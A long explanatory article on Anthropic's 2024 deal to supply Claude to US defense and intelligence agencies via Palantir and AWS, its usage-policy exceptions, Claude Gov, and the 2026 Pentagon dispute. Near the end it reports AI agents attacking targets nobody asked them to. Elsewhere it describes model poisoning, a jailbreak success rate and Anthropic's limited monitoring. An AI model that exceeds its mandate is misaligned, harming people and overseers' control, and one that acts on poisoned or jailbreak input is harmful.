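# Anthropic's 2024 deal with Palantir and AWS to supply Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies

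## What Anthropic agreed to supply, and on what terms

In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir Technologies and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Claude is a large language model, which is software that learns from very large collections of text. It can answer questions, summarize documents, write code and, given the right tools, carry out tasks for a user. Critics said the deal contradicted Anthropic's safety mission. Anthropic replied that supporting the security of democracies is responsible work if some uses stay forbidden. The relationship grew for more than a year, until the Pentagon demanded in early 2026 that Anthropic drop its remaining restrictions and Anthropic refused to drop two of them.

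Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Anthropic later filed against the government. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors can weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Palantir sells data-analysis software, mainly to government and defense customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon was also a key investor in Anthropic, so it stood to gain from the deal both as an investor and as the cloud provider.

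### The announcement of 7 November 2024

Anthropic and Palantir announced that agencies would get the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 model families within Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which Palantir ran in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6 (IL6). IL6 is the Defense Department's standard for cloud systems that hold classified data up to the secret level, one step below top secret. AWS provided the underlying cloud and SageMaker, its service for running machine-learning models. The product was already live when the companies announced it.

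The companies listed desk work for Claude. It would process large volumes of data quickly, identify patterns and trends, help staff review and prepare documents, and help officials make decisions in time-sensitive situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said an American insurer had automated much of its underwriting with 78 AI agents running on AIP and Claude, cutting a two-week process to three hours. He promised the same advantage to the US government "and its allies", although the rest of the announcement concerns only US agencies.

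The companies left out a good deal. They gave no price, no duration, no names of agencies and no contract text, and they did not list a single forbidden use. (Palantir's standard warning to investors, at the foot of the announcement, mentions "the amount and the terms of the contract". Neither appears anywhere above it.)

Because of this structure, Anthropic was one step removed from the people using its product. Its rules reached the Pentagon through the platform partners who agreed to them. Palantir was still the main channel in March 2026, when its chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs."

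### The government exceptions of June 2024

The limits on how customers could use Claude were set out in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in a version that took effect on 6 June 2024, five months before the deal. Those limits would have ruled out much of what an intelligence agency does. Customers could not use Claude to design or produce weapons, break into computer systems, pick out content for a government to censor, or track a person's location or communications without consent. Anthropic listed "battlefield management applications" under the ban on tracking.

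Anthropic also allowed itself exceptions to these rules. It could sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fitted the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, provided that Anthropic judged the remaining limits and safeguards adequate, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

The same month Anthropic announced that it was making use of the clause. It had put two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, on AWS services for the intelligence community and other government users, and it had written contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". These government exceptions opened up one category of work, legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic gave three examples:

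- combating human trafficking
- identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns
- warning of potential military activities in advance, so that diplomats have time to prevent or deter them

All other restrictions in the Usage Policy still applied to these agencies. Anthropic cited its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The Palantir deal had the same terms, according to an Anthropic employee who checked internally after the announcement.

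The three examples are all preventive, which makes the exception sound narrower than it is. Foreign intelligence analysis also includes locating enemy units. An analyst could pass a unit's location to someone planning a strike without Claude being directly involved with a weapon. Where Anthropic drew the line between analyzing intelligence and using a weapon would depend on the wording of the clauses, which Anthropic described in its announcement but did not reproduce.

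Anthropic also wrote that the exceptions applied "at present" only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. According to AI Productivity, a site that covers AI tools, ASL-1 is for systems with minimal capabilities, such as a chess bot, ASL-2 corresponds to current best practice in the industry, and ASL-3 begins when a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

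In 2024 this condition excluded nothing, because every Claude model was at ASL-2. It could only begin to have an effect in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4. BrainAI Pro's *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025) gives that date.

It is unclear what happened to the condition after that. A few weeks later, Anthropic announced special models for national security customers without giving their safety level. A federal judge who set out the Pentagon's terms in 2026 did not mention the condition either. Anthropic may have dropped it, or may have kept agencies on lower-rated models for a time; the words "at present" allowed either. The more likely guess is that it lapsed without an announcement, since the Pentagon was praising Claude's "exquisite capabilities" by February 2026 and had presumably not spent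 the year using the weaker models.

### How the arrangement grew in 2025

From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security customers, through partner platforms, as before. Anthropic announced the models publicly in June and restricted access to people who work in classified environments. It said that, compared with commercial Claude, the models refused less often when handling classified information, and were better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, using languages and dialects that matter for national security, and interpreting complex cybersecurity data. Agencies could use them for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment, compared with a single category of use in June 2024.

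Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, and a model trained to be cautious with secret documents will be cautious even when the reader is authorized to see them. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. For the military, Anthropic loosened Claude's handling of documents, and it said in its court complaint that Claude Gov is also less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis.

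In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon could have spent far less, though press coverage tends to treat the ceiling as the value of the deal. It was Anthropic's first direct agreement with that office, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar ones. The contract was a "prototype other transaction agreement", a form the Pentagon uses for experimental work outside the normal purchasing rules. Anthropic would help the Pentagon find uses for AI, build prototypes and fine-tune them on the department's data, work with defense experts on how adversaries might use AI, and exchange performance data.

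Around the same time, the Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for its most sensitive unclassified cloud work (FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5). In August the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government. On classified networks, Claude still ran inside the products of partners such as Palantir.

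On 27 August 2025 Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Its members included former senators and former leaders from the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the Energy Department and the Justice Department, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. They were to help Anthropic identify and develop "high-impact applications". ExecutiveBiz lists two more tasks, expanding public-private partnerships and supporting industry standards that would drive a "race to the top". These tasks are mostly business development, with some standard-setting, and don't include checking what agencies did with Claude.

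By early 2026 Claude was reportedly the most widely used frontier model in the Defense Department and the only one on its classified systems.

### What Anthropic could control once a model was in use

The customer was using Anthropic's models more and more. The best evidence of how Anthropic could hold the customer to its rules comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the judge issued that August in the lawsuit that followed the break. The judge treated the following facts as undisputed.

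1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Defense Department or to one of its main contractors. Its role in the deployment goes no further than that.
2. The cloud provider and the department test the model before they approve it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with that of other models and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback.
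3. Once in place, the model stays fixed. It cannot change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Ordinary software gets updates. Here Anthropic has to train a whole new model, which then goes through testing again.
4. The department's staff use the model, and Anthropic cannot see their prompts. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor has no power to block anything or affect the model's behavior.
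5. The usage limits exist only in the contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the department uses Claude.

Much of this account rests on evidence that Anthropic submitted, but it is probably sound. Anthropic had a motive to play down its control over its models, because the government had accused it of being able to sabotage them in the middle of a military operation. The government had an equally strong motive to prove that Anthropic had such control, and it possessed the systems in question, but it produced no evidence. Its lawyers eventually backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door.

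On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and it can throttle, suspend or cut off an account that breaks the Usage Policy. It gave up all of these controls with Claude Gov. The only safeguard built into the model that can still stop a request is its trained tendency to refuse, which Anthropic had reduced for these customers, so the model may answer a request that breaks the contract.

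That leaves Anthropic with the remedies any supplier has: it could complain to Palantir, withhold the next model, or go to court. It might also have been able to request information about how Claude was used. Anthropic's terms for federal customers who buy through a reseller require them to cooperate with reasonable requests of this kind, but those are not the terms of the Palantir contract, which may or may not contain something similar. Even if it does, Anthropic would have to take the answer on trust, and a customer doing classified work might not be free to give one. If an agency did break the rules, Anthropic would most likely learn of it from the press.

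### From the 2024 terms to those of January 2026

By January 2026, the partners who supplied the Pentagon were working under a special version of the Usage Policy. The District Court described some of what it allowed, and the table compares this with what Anthropic had published in June 2024.

| Activity | June 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
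| Intelligence collection | Not among the published exceptions | Some kinds allowed |
| Cyber operations | "Malicious" operations forbidden | Offensive operations allowed |
| Weapons | Design or use forbidden | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden; other limits not public |
| Surveillance | Tracking people without consent forbidden | Mass surveillance of Americans forbidden; other limits not public |
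| Models covered | ASL-2 only | No level mentioned |

Collection goes beyond analysis because it involves obtaining material, not just working on what someone has already gathered. In its complaint, Anthropic still described its government addendum as covering "lawfully collected" foreign intelligence. The judge did not specify which kinds of collection the new terms permitted.

The cyber row can be read in two ways. The more obvious reading is that Anthropic forbade an activity in 2024 and allowed it by 2026. The other is that "malicious" and "offensive" are different categories, so the 2024 ban never covered lawful state operations and the later terms only made this explicit. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's network is malicious, for example, but a military unit that breaks into an enemy's air defense network under lawful orders is conducting an offensive operation, and its lawyers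 would deny that it is malicious.

The older documents suggest otherwise. In 2024 Anthropic forbade customers to "gain unauthorized access to computer systems or networks", and the only published exception was for intelligence analysis. Breaking into an enemy network is unauthorized access, even under lawful orders. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* is clearer still, since it bars ordinary customers from exploiting a vulnerability "without authorization of the system owner", which an enemy would not give. So this was probably a real loosening, made at some unannounced point in between. By February 2026 the company was open about the result. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists "cyber operations" among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, alongside intelligence analysis and operational planning.

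Every version of the terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The judge found that the Pentagon's terms had contained both bans "at all times". Anthropic's Usage Policy of June 2024 did not mention either practice by name, but it contained much broader bans on weapons and on tracking people. The two limits are best understood as the part of those broader bans that Anthropic would not give up. Amodei used "autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. Anthropic did not object to partly autonomous weapons, which Amodei called vital to the defense of democracy.

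Anthropic offered to drop most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, so these were not the only ones still in force when the dispute began. Most of what is known about the others comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and wanted them removed. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", and that one of those things was planning kinetic strikes, meaning attacks with weapons such as missiles and bombs. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic's contract banned "lethal" or "kinetic" applications. According to Mike Stone of Reuters, Michael made a similar complaint in public about limits on planning and executing combat operations, but did not name the supplier on that occasion.

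It is unclear how a ban on planning strikes fits with Amodei's "operational planning", but they could both be true, because an officer can plan fuel, routes and timing without choosing what to hit. Michael may also have been reading older terms that Anthropic had relaxed by January. He was in a public fight with the company, which is a reason to expect the least flattering description of its contract. Michael blamed Biden administration officials for signing the first Anthropic deals. That fits the Palantir arrangement of November 2024 but not the $200 million agreement, which the Pentagon signed six months into President Trump's term, while both of the limits it later found intolerable were in force.

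## The critics' case that the deal contradicted Anthropic's safety mission

The deal drew criticism within a day from people with very different views. Technology reporters thought Anthropic was abandoning its brand. Some safety engineers, whose field covers systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, thought language models were too unreliable for military work. Others distrusted Palantir, or US intelligence agencies in general. But on LessWrong, a forum where many members fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, several of Anthropic's usual critics thought the deal was fine.

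The LessWrong discussion began with a comment in *evhub's Shortform* by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. He supported the deal and disclosed that he had run his comment by Anthropic first. A self-described "common critic of Anthropic" mostly agreed, arguing that hardly any of the risk from AI comes from military technology or intelligence analysis. Another participant, Ben Pace, found it odd that anyone would single out this deal for disgust when Anthropic was building "potentially-omnicidal-minds" and its leaders almost never debated that with serious critics. Whether the deal looks like a betrayal of Anthropic's mission depends a lot on which harms a safety company is supposed to prevent.

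### Trading on a reputation for caution

Anthropic asks lawmakers, customers and recruits to trust it with a dangerous technology, saying it is more careful than its rivals. The critics assume that a careful company would keep that technology away from military and intelligence agencies. If they are right, Anthropic gave up that trust when it sold to those agencies.

Futurism made this argument the day after the announcement, opening with "So much for putting safety first." It contrasted the deal with Anthropic's slogan of "safety at the frontier" and asked whether the company was only interested in money, since it was preparing to raise funds at a rumored $40 billion valuation. The Daily Upside's *AI Startup Anthropic to Partner With Palantir, AWS* also emphasized how lucrative the military market is.

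In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI. Google withdrew and Palantir took over the work. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* says that many AI developers, including Meta and Anthropic, then banned military uses of their models, and that these two companies began allowing them at about the same time in 2024. The charge of betrayal fits Anthropic much better than Meta, which had never asked for trust on the grounds of its caution, and it wouldn't apply to most military suppliers at all.

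Hubinger had worried in his opening comment about "Everything-Bagel AI Safety", adapting a phrase the journalist Ezra Klein had used for liberal projects that try to serve too many goals at once. He thought a safety company should concentrate on catastrophes, and that it would do that job worse if it also had to prevent every possible misuse by a government.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks safety means preventing catastrophe, but it defends Anthropic less well. The company had published bans on weapons work, censorship and tracking people, and so had told the public that it was also cautious about ordinary misuse. One commenter in the effective altruism community concluded that AI safety, for Anthropic, must mean preventing unintended harm rather than harm in general.

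### Palantir, and uses that outsiders cannot see

The objection to Palantir starts with what it sells. Gizmodo's *Palantir Adds an AI Company to Its Arsenal* reports that in May 2024 Palantir won a $480 million deal for the Maven Smart System, a prototype that identifies and targets enemies for the US Army. One commenter in evhub's thread had no great problem with working with the military but worried about Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder.

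Other commenters cared more about the agencies. They argued as follows:

1. US agencies have broken rules of this kind before. The Snowden leaks showed them spying on Americans despite the law, and they ran disinformation campaigns on Facebook despite Facebook's ban.
2. Classified work is out of reach of Anthropic's staff, as well as of journalists and researchers.
3. So there is no good reason to expect the contract to stop an agency that badly wants to do something it forbids.

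They also proposed a remedy, which was to let a few Anthropic employees check how agencies used the models.

By then an Anthropic employee had quoted to critics the list of uses the contract prohibited, which included disinformation and domestic surveillance. One critic had also asked how Anthropic regulated the agencies' use of Claude, but the employee's reply did not address that. The District Court's later findings suggest that Anthropic had no good answer, since it could not see the department's prompts. According to Emil Michael's account in a podcast, reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether US forces had used Claude in their January 2026 raid on Venezuela.

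There are two milder replies. In *Palantir Teams With Anthropic to Arm U.S. Defense With Cutting-Edge AI*, Suciu (2024) interviewed Kevin Krewell, an industry analyst who expected mundane work such as summarizing reports, making charts and translating. He is probably right about most prompts, but the critics were worried about the rest. Palantir's Alex Karp said in 2026 that there was "never a sense" that anyone would use AI products for domestic surveillance (Mathews, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*). His word will not settle much, because he runs the company under suspicion.

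Stephen Fowler, another LessWrong commenter, asked Hubinger whether a harder case would change his mind. In it, Claude analyzes social media and phone data to list people who sympathize with a foreign union movement. The US gives the list to a friendly despot, who has tens of thousands of activists and their families tortured to death. The example is extreme, but Claude's analysis could count as legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, which the government exceptions allowed, so even perfect oversight of the contract might not have caught it.

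Any sale to a classified network raises the secrecy problem, although a middleman makes it worse. The objection to Palantir applies only to sales through Palantir, and Anthropic's was not the first. Palantir had announced in August 2024 that it would offer Microsoft's language models to military and intelligence customers on the same platform.

### Exceptions that Anthropic writes and judges

Some critics expected Anthropic to loosen the limits over time, even if every agency obeyed them. Anthropic could grant new exceptions without anyone's consent and without publishing them. They thought the government, a rich customer, would ask for more, and that Anthropic would have a reason to agree because it needed money to keep up with its competitors.

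One commenter in evhub's thread found support for this in Anthropic's support page, which introduced foreign intelligence analysis with "for example" and so left room for unlisted exceptions. If there were no others, the commenter argued, Anthropic could promise to publish every exception it made. The commenter added that a company full of alignment researchers might have treated the clause as practice in designing a mechanism that keeps a powerful agent within its bounds, and judged the clause "a complete failure" by that standard.

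Another participant made the same forecast without indignation. This person wrote that Anthropic would probably allow weapons development if it became profitable enough, and that nobody should call this a broken promise because usage policies are not commitments.

The argument depends on the original limits being about right. The best reply came from someone else in the thread, who guessed that the ban on weapons work was already too strict. If so, some widening would be an improvement. The Anthropic employee replied that the company had announced its terms in June and kept them public. That was true in November 2024 but could not bind Anthropic later.

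The forecast turned out mostly right. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and Anthropic had not announced either change. But Anthropic refused to drop the two limits and lost the customer, which someone who expected it to give up anything for enough money would not have predicted.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, pointed to another retreat, the scaling back of Anthropic's main safety pledge. Anthropic made the change in February 2026, citing competition, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Hegseth threatens to blackball Anthropic AI*. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf said such voluntary policies were "never sufficient to guarantee any meaningful safety guardrails". The pledge was about when to stop training models, so the change is evidence that competition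 can weaken Anthropic's promises, but little evidence about its dealings with military customers. Khlaaf's point applies to any company that polices itself, whoever its customers are.

### Speeding up the AI race

Anthropic warns that a race to build ever more powerful AI could end in disaster. Critics argue that the company contributes to this race by supplying military customers, who bring developers money and political support and give rival states a reason to catch up.

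People on LessWrong accused Anthropic of contradicting its safety mission, but mostly for reasons other than the Palantir deal. When Hubinger asked in a separate discussion what Anthropic should do differently, one respondent wrote that it had "substantially accelerated the AI arms race", and another that its contribution to safety probably did not make up for that. Both were referring to Anthropic's habit of building stronger models. A third, J Bostock, complained that *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Amodei, argues for the US government to seek global hegemony through AI.

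One commenter guessed that the deal would "somewhat exacerbate risk" for another reason. The commenter saw only about a 15% chance that today's methods could be enough to align powerful AI. In that case, the commenter argued, a model's behavior would depend a good deal on its training, so training it for lethal work would make failure more likely. The 2024 deal covered Anthropic's ordinary models, so this was a concern about the future. Claude Gov, which was trained to refuse fewer military requests, made the concern slightly more concrete, although such training is very different from training a model to kill.

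In the comment that began the discussion, Hubinger had already argued that the US government is an extremely important actor on catastrophic risk, and that trying to keep AI away from it was not a viable strategy. A commenter added that the National Security Agency would otherwise build its own models on its own chips. Tao Lin disagreed about viability, because bureaucracy and exclusive contracts with old suppliers could well hold up military AI by two years or more. (Lin still thought the deal was probably good.)

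The race argument seems to be the critics' weakest objection to this deal. Anthropic was putting existing models on a government network, and it would have trained their successors for commercial customers anyway. Even if Lin is right about the delay, Anthropic could not have caused it by declining the deal, since Meta's and Microsoft's models were also available. The argument is stronger against military sales by the whole industry, but in that form it isn't much of an objection to Anthropic specifically.

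### Unreliable models, personal data and tampering

The technical objection predates the deal. In October 2024, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* that commercial models were unfit for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They criticized policymakers for focusing on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and neglecting the military uses already under way. Anthropic's safety levels have the same emphasis, so helping to choose bombing targets would not bring a model any closer to ASL-3.

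Part of the critics' case concerns personal data. Developers train models on information about civilians, which they scrape from the web or buy. An attacker can sometimes recover some of this data by studying a model's answers, and attempts to make a model "unlearn" data can expose it further. Data that companies collected for advertising could therefore contribute to a target list or help a foreign government track Americans.

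They also worried about tampering. An adversary can create a hidden flaw for later use by planting documents on the web for a developer to scrape, or by corrupting the human feedback that shapes a model's behavior. Military buyers normally require traceability, a record of where every component came from, and developers cannot provide one for a model they trained on the open web. Khlaaf later cited Anthropic's finding that about 250 documents can be enough to change a model's behavior.

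Nobody at Anthropic seems to have answered this paper directly. A classified network helps with the first problem because outsiders cannot query the model there, which also weakens Futurism's worry about a chatbot leaking secrets. It does not address tampering that took place before the model arrived. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that separate military models would still be inaccurate.

The error rate is hard to establish. Khlaaf told PBS that Maven's accuracy averaged about 50%, "not far from flipping a coin", and fell to 30% in some situations. Airwars gives a figure under 30% for desert terrain. These numbers are alarming, but they appear to describe software that recognizes objects in images, and they don't measure Claude. The coin comparison is also misleading, because a system guessing at random among many kinds of object would be right far less than half the time.

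Khlaaf also said that general commercial models are less accurate at military tasks than purpose-built ones, but there is little evidence of this for current language models. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) found that the military had adopted language models much faster than anyone could test them for real-world risks, and that the companies set most of their own safety standards. The 2024 complaint that chatbots invent facts has probably weakened the most, because Claude has improved so much, but a more capable model can still fail in conditions nobody has tested.

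Khlaaf's best argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy figures, starts from Amodei's 2026 statement that models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. She argued that they are therefore not reliable enough to recommend targets either, because people tend to accept what a computer recommends, especially in a hurry. An unnamed source close to Anthropic nearly conceded this. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports the source's view that AI was not reliable enough for "life-or-death targeting", without mentioning whether a human approves the target.

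The military replies that humans make the final decision, but the value of their review depends on how much time they have. Khlaaf said the military hopes to select a thousand targets an hour with 20 people, which would give each person 72 seconds per target. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* reports that US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. At that pace, 20 people working around the clock would have had almost half an hour per target. Her argument is therefore much stronger against the pace the Pentagon wants than against the pace of that first day.

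Others think focusing on Claude is a mistake. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Palantir's Maven system, which contains Claude, mattered more to US targeting than Claude did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) also describes Claude as one part of a larger system, but says that system is dangerously fast. These accounts shift some of the blame from Anthropic to Palantir and the Pentagon. The technical objection applies to every company that sells language models for targeting.

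### Whether the 2026 dispute changed anyone's mind

None of the named critics from 2024 seems to have withdrawn an objection after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands. Khlaaf's criticism became harsher, and she treated Amodei's remarks on reliability as an admission that she had been right.

Critics who joined in 2026 gave Anthropic limited credit. Dash (2026), in *A cookie for Dario*, welcomed the refusal but thought that declining to enable war crimes was too low a bar for praise. A guest on Science Friday pointed out that Amodei accepted autonomous weapons in principle and had offered to help develop them with future versions of Claude. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who defended Anthropic, said hypocrisy was the most common charge but thought it mistaken.

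*Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) lends some support to the objection to Palantir as a partner. It traces the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon to the way the Pentagon now builds its software, with general-purpose models inside other companies' products. The critics in 2024 feared what Palantir's customers would do with Claude, but they did not predict that the partnership would also damage Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon.

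Jack Shanahan led Project Maven when Google's employees revolted against it. Fortune (2026) reported that he called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said he had more sympathy for its position than he'd had for Google's in 2018.

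## Anthropic's case that supplying democracies is responsible work

Anthropic does not seem to have published a full defense of the Palantir deal. Its announcements of government work are short and mostly promotional. The reasoning is in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, most of them published long after the contract. Across these essays, he argues that powerful AI will decide which countries are militarily strong and that authoritarian governments will use it, so democracies have to stay ahead. He also argues that a careful supplier is better placed than a careless one to prevent the worst uses.

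### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* came out in October 2024, a month before the deal. It is mostly an optimistic essay about medicine and poverty, but Amodei was gloomier about war and politics. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy and thought it would improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips away from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition, until its worst adversaries preferred joining to competing.

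In later essays, Amodei makes stronger claims about the military advantage of powerful AI, which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) compares fighting a military that had such a system to a war between mice and humans. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) imagines 100 million of these geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on weapons research. He thought a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He does not derive these illustrations from any actual system or battle.

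There is more evidence for the second step. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and communications surveillance in Xinjiang. It also says the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Amodei expects worse because dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and AI could replace those who refuse.

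In 2024 Amodei wrote only that his strategy would require AI companies and democratic governments to cooperate closely. In January 2026 he connected the strategy to Anthropic's own contracts, writing that helping democracies resist autocracies was "the reason Anthropic considers it important to provide AI" to defense and intelligence agencies in the US and allied countries.

### What a careful supplier adds

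Anthropic has explained this step least. When it announced its $200 million Pentagon agreement in 2025, it wrote that safety testing and "strict usage policies" made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. In its June 2024 post on government exceptions, Anthropic also promised to evaluate its partnerships and their impacts regularly, but it does not appear to have published any evaluations.

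Anthropic's more general argument for its own existence is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that when many actors can build AI, how they build it "matters enormously". Its examples include safeguards against biological weapons, careful training, and a willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

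Those are mostly choices that a developer makes before it hands a model over. On the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic could not see prompts or shut Claude down, so it could exercise care only through the model's training, the wording of the contract and the threat of withholding the next model. The argument for a careful supplier therefore depends on the customer keeping its word, or wanting the next Claude enough to comply.

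### Where the two limits come from

Amodei argued in the January 2026 essay that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He applied this rule to four tools that worried him. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". He considered fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions harder cases, because democracies have legitimate uses for both.

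The ban on mass surveillance of Americans follows from this rule. Amodei does not want to leave the matter to the law because existing law assumes surveillance takes a lot of work. He wrote that the government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution, but until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings. In his February 2026 statement, he pointed out that agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life.

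Amodei gave two reasons for the limit on lethal autonomous warfare. The first is that current models are not reliable enough and would put American troops and civilians at risk. This reason would no longer apply if the models improved enough, and Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. The second is that soldiers exercise judgment and can refuse an unlawful order. Amodei's main fear in January was that there would be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to run a drone army alone. Better models would increase that danger, so Anthropic could not consistently drop the limit just because the models had become reliable. It would also need the oversight that Amodei says does not exist yet.

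The two limits don't cover everything the rule implies. Propaganda was a red line in January, but Amodei did not mention it in his February statement. Anthropic's general Usage Policy had banned disinformation campaigns, and the company may have seen no dispute about propaganda. The surveillance limit protects only Americans. Amodei supported "lawful foreign intelligence" but does not seem to have otherwise addressed mass surveillance of Germans or Japanese, which would fit badly with a coalition of democracies.

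### Whether a lead makes the race safer

Anthropic answers the charge of racing by arguing that a comfortable lead leaves room for caution. *2028* argued that if Chinese labs are close behind, American and Chinese companies will rush out models and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it said would also help in safety talks with China. As evidence that Chinese labs take less care, it noted that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results. It also cited US government tests in which a well-known trick for getting around safeguards led a DeepSeek model to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

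This is a decent reason to want American labs ahead, but a much weaker reason to sell to the Pentagon, because Anthropic itself says the lead comes mainly from chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Installing Claude on a classified network doesn't add to that advantage. It does help with what Anthropic calls "domestic adoption", but Anthropic ranks model capability above adoption.

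If the deal barely sped up the race because Claude already existed, it also barely lengthened the lead, which is awkward for the deal's defenders. It could, however, turn an existing lead into something the military could use.

Others doubt the whole strategy. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests, regardless of one's ethics. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume the US would still control an AI that powerful.

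After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic cites this in its paper to show how urgent the competition is, though an analyst who wanted a larger budget might write the same thing.

On control, Amodei himself has moved a long way. In October 2024 he wanted democracies to scale quickly, and in January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons:

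- AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since the summer.
- In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

He still wants the US to keep its lead, and believes a coordinated slowdown would allow that. His change of mind leaves the case for supplying the government mostly intact, because an agency can use an existing model without anyone training the next one faster. It weakens the 2024 plan more, because under that plan democracies would make themselves safe partly by moving fast.

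### When the abuse comes from an elected government

Amodei said little in *Machines of Loving Grace* about a democracy misusing its own AI. Current Affairs objected that he was handing a terrible power to the world's most lethal military, whose commander had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission.

He has answered part of this. In January 2026 he ranked democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors that worried him. He noted that safeguards against using an army on its own people were already eroding in some democracies. He compared AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. In June he proposed laws, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, an end to bulk purchases of Americans' data for surveillance, and possibly an "off switch" that would let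 judges or a legal review panel shut down autonomous weapons.

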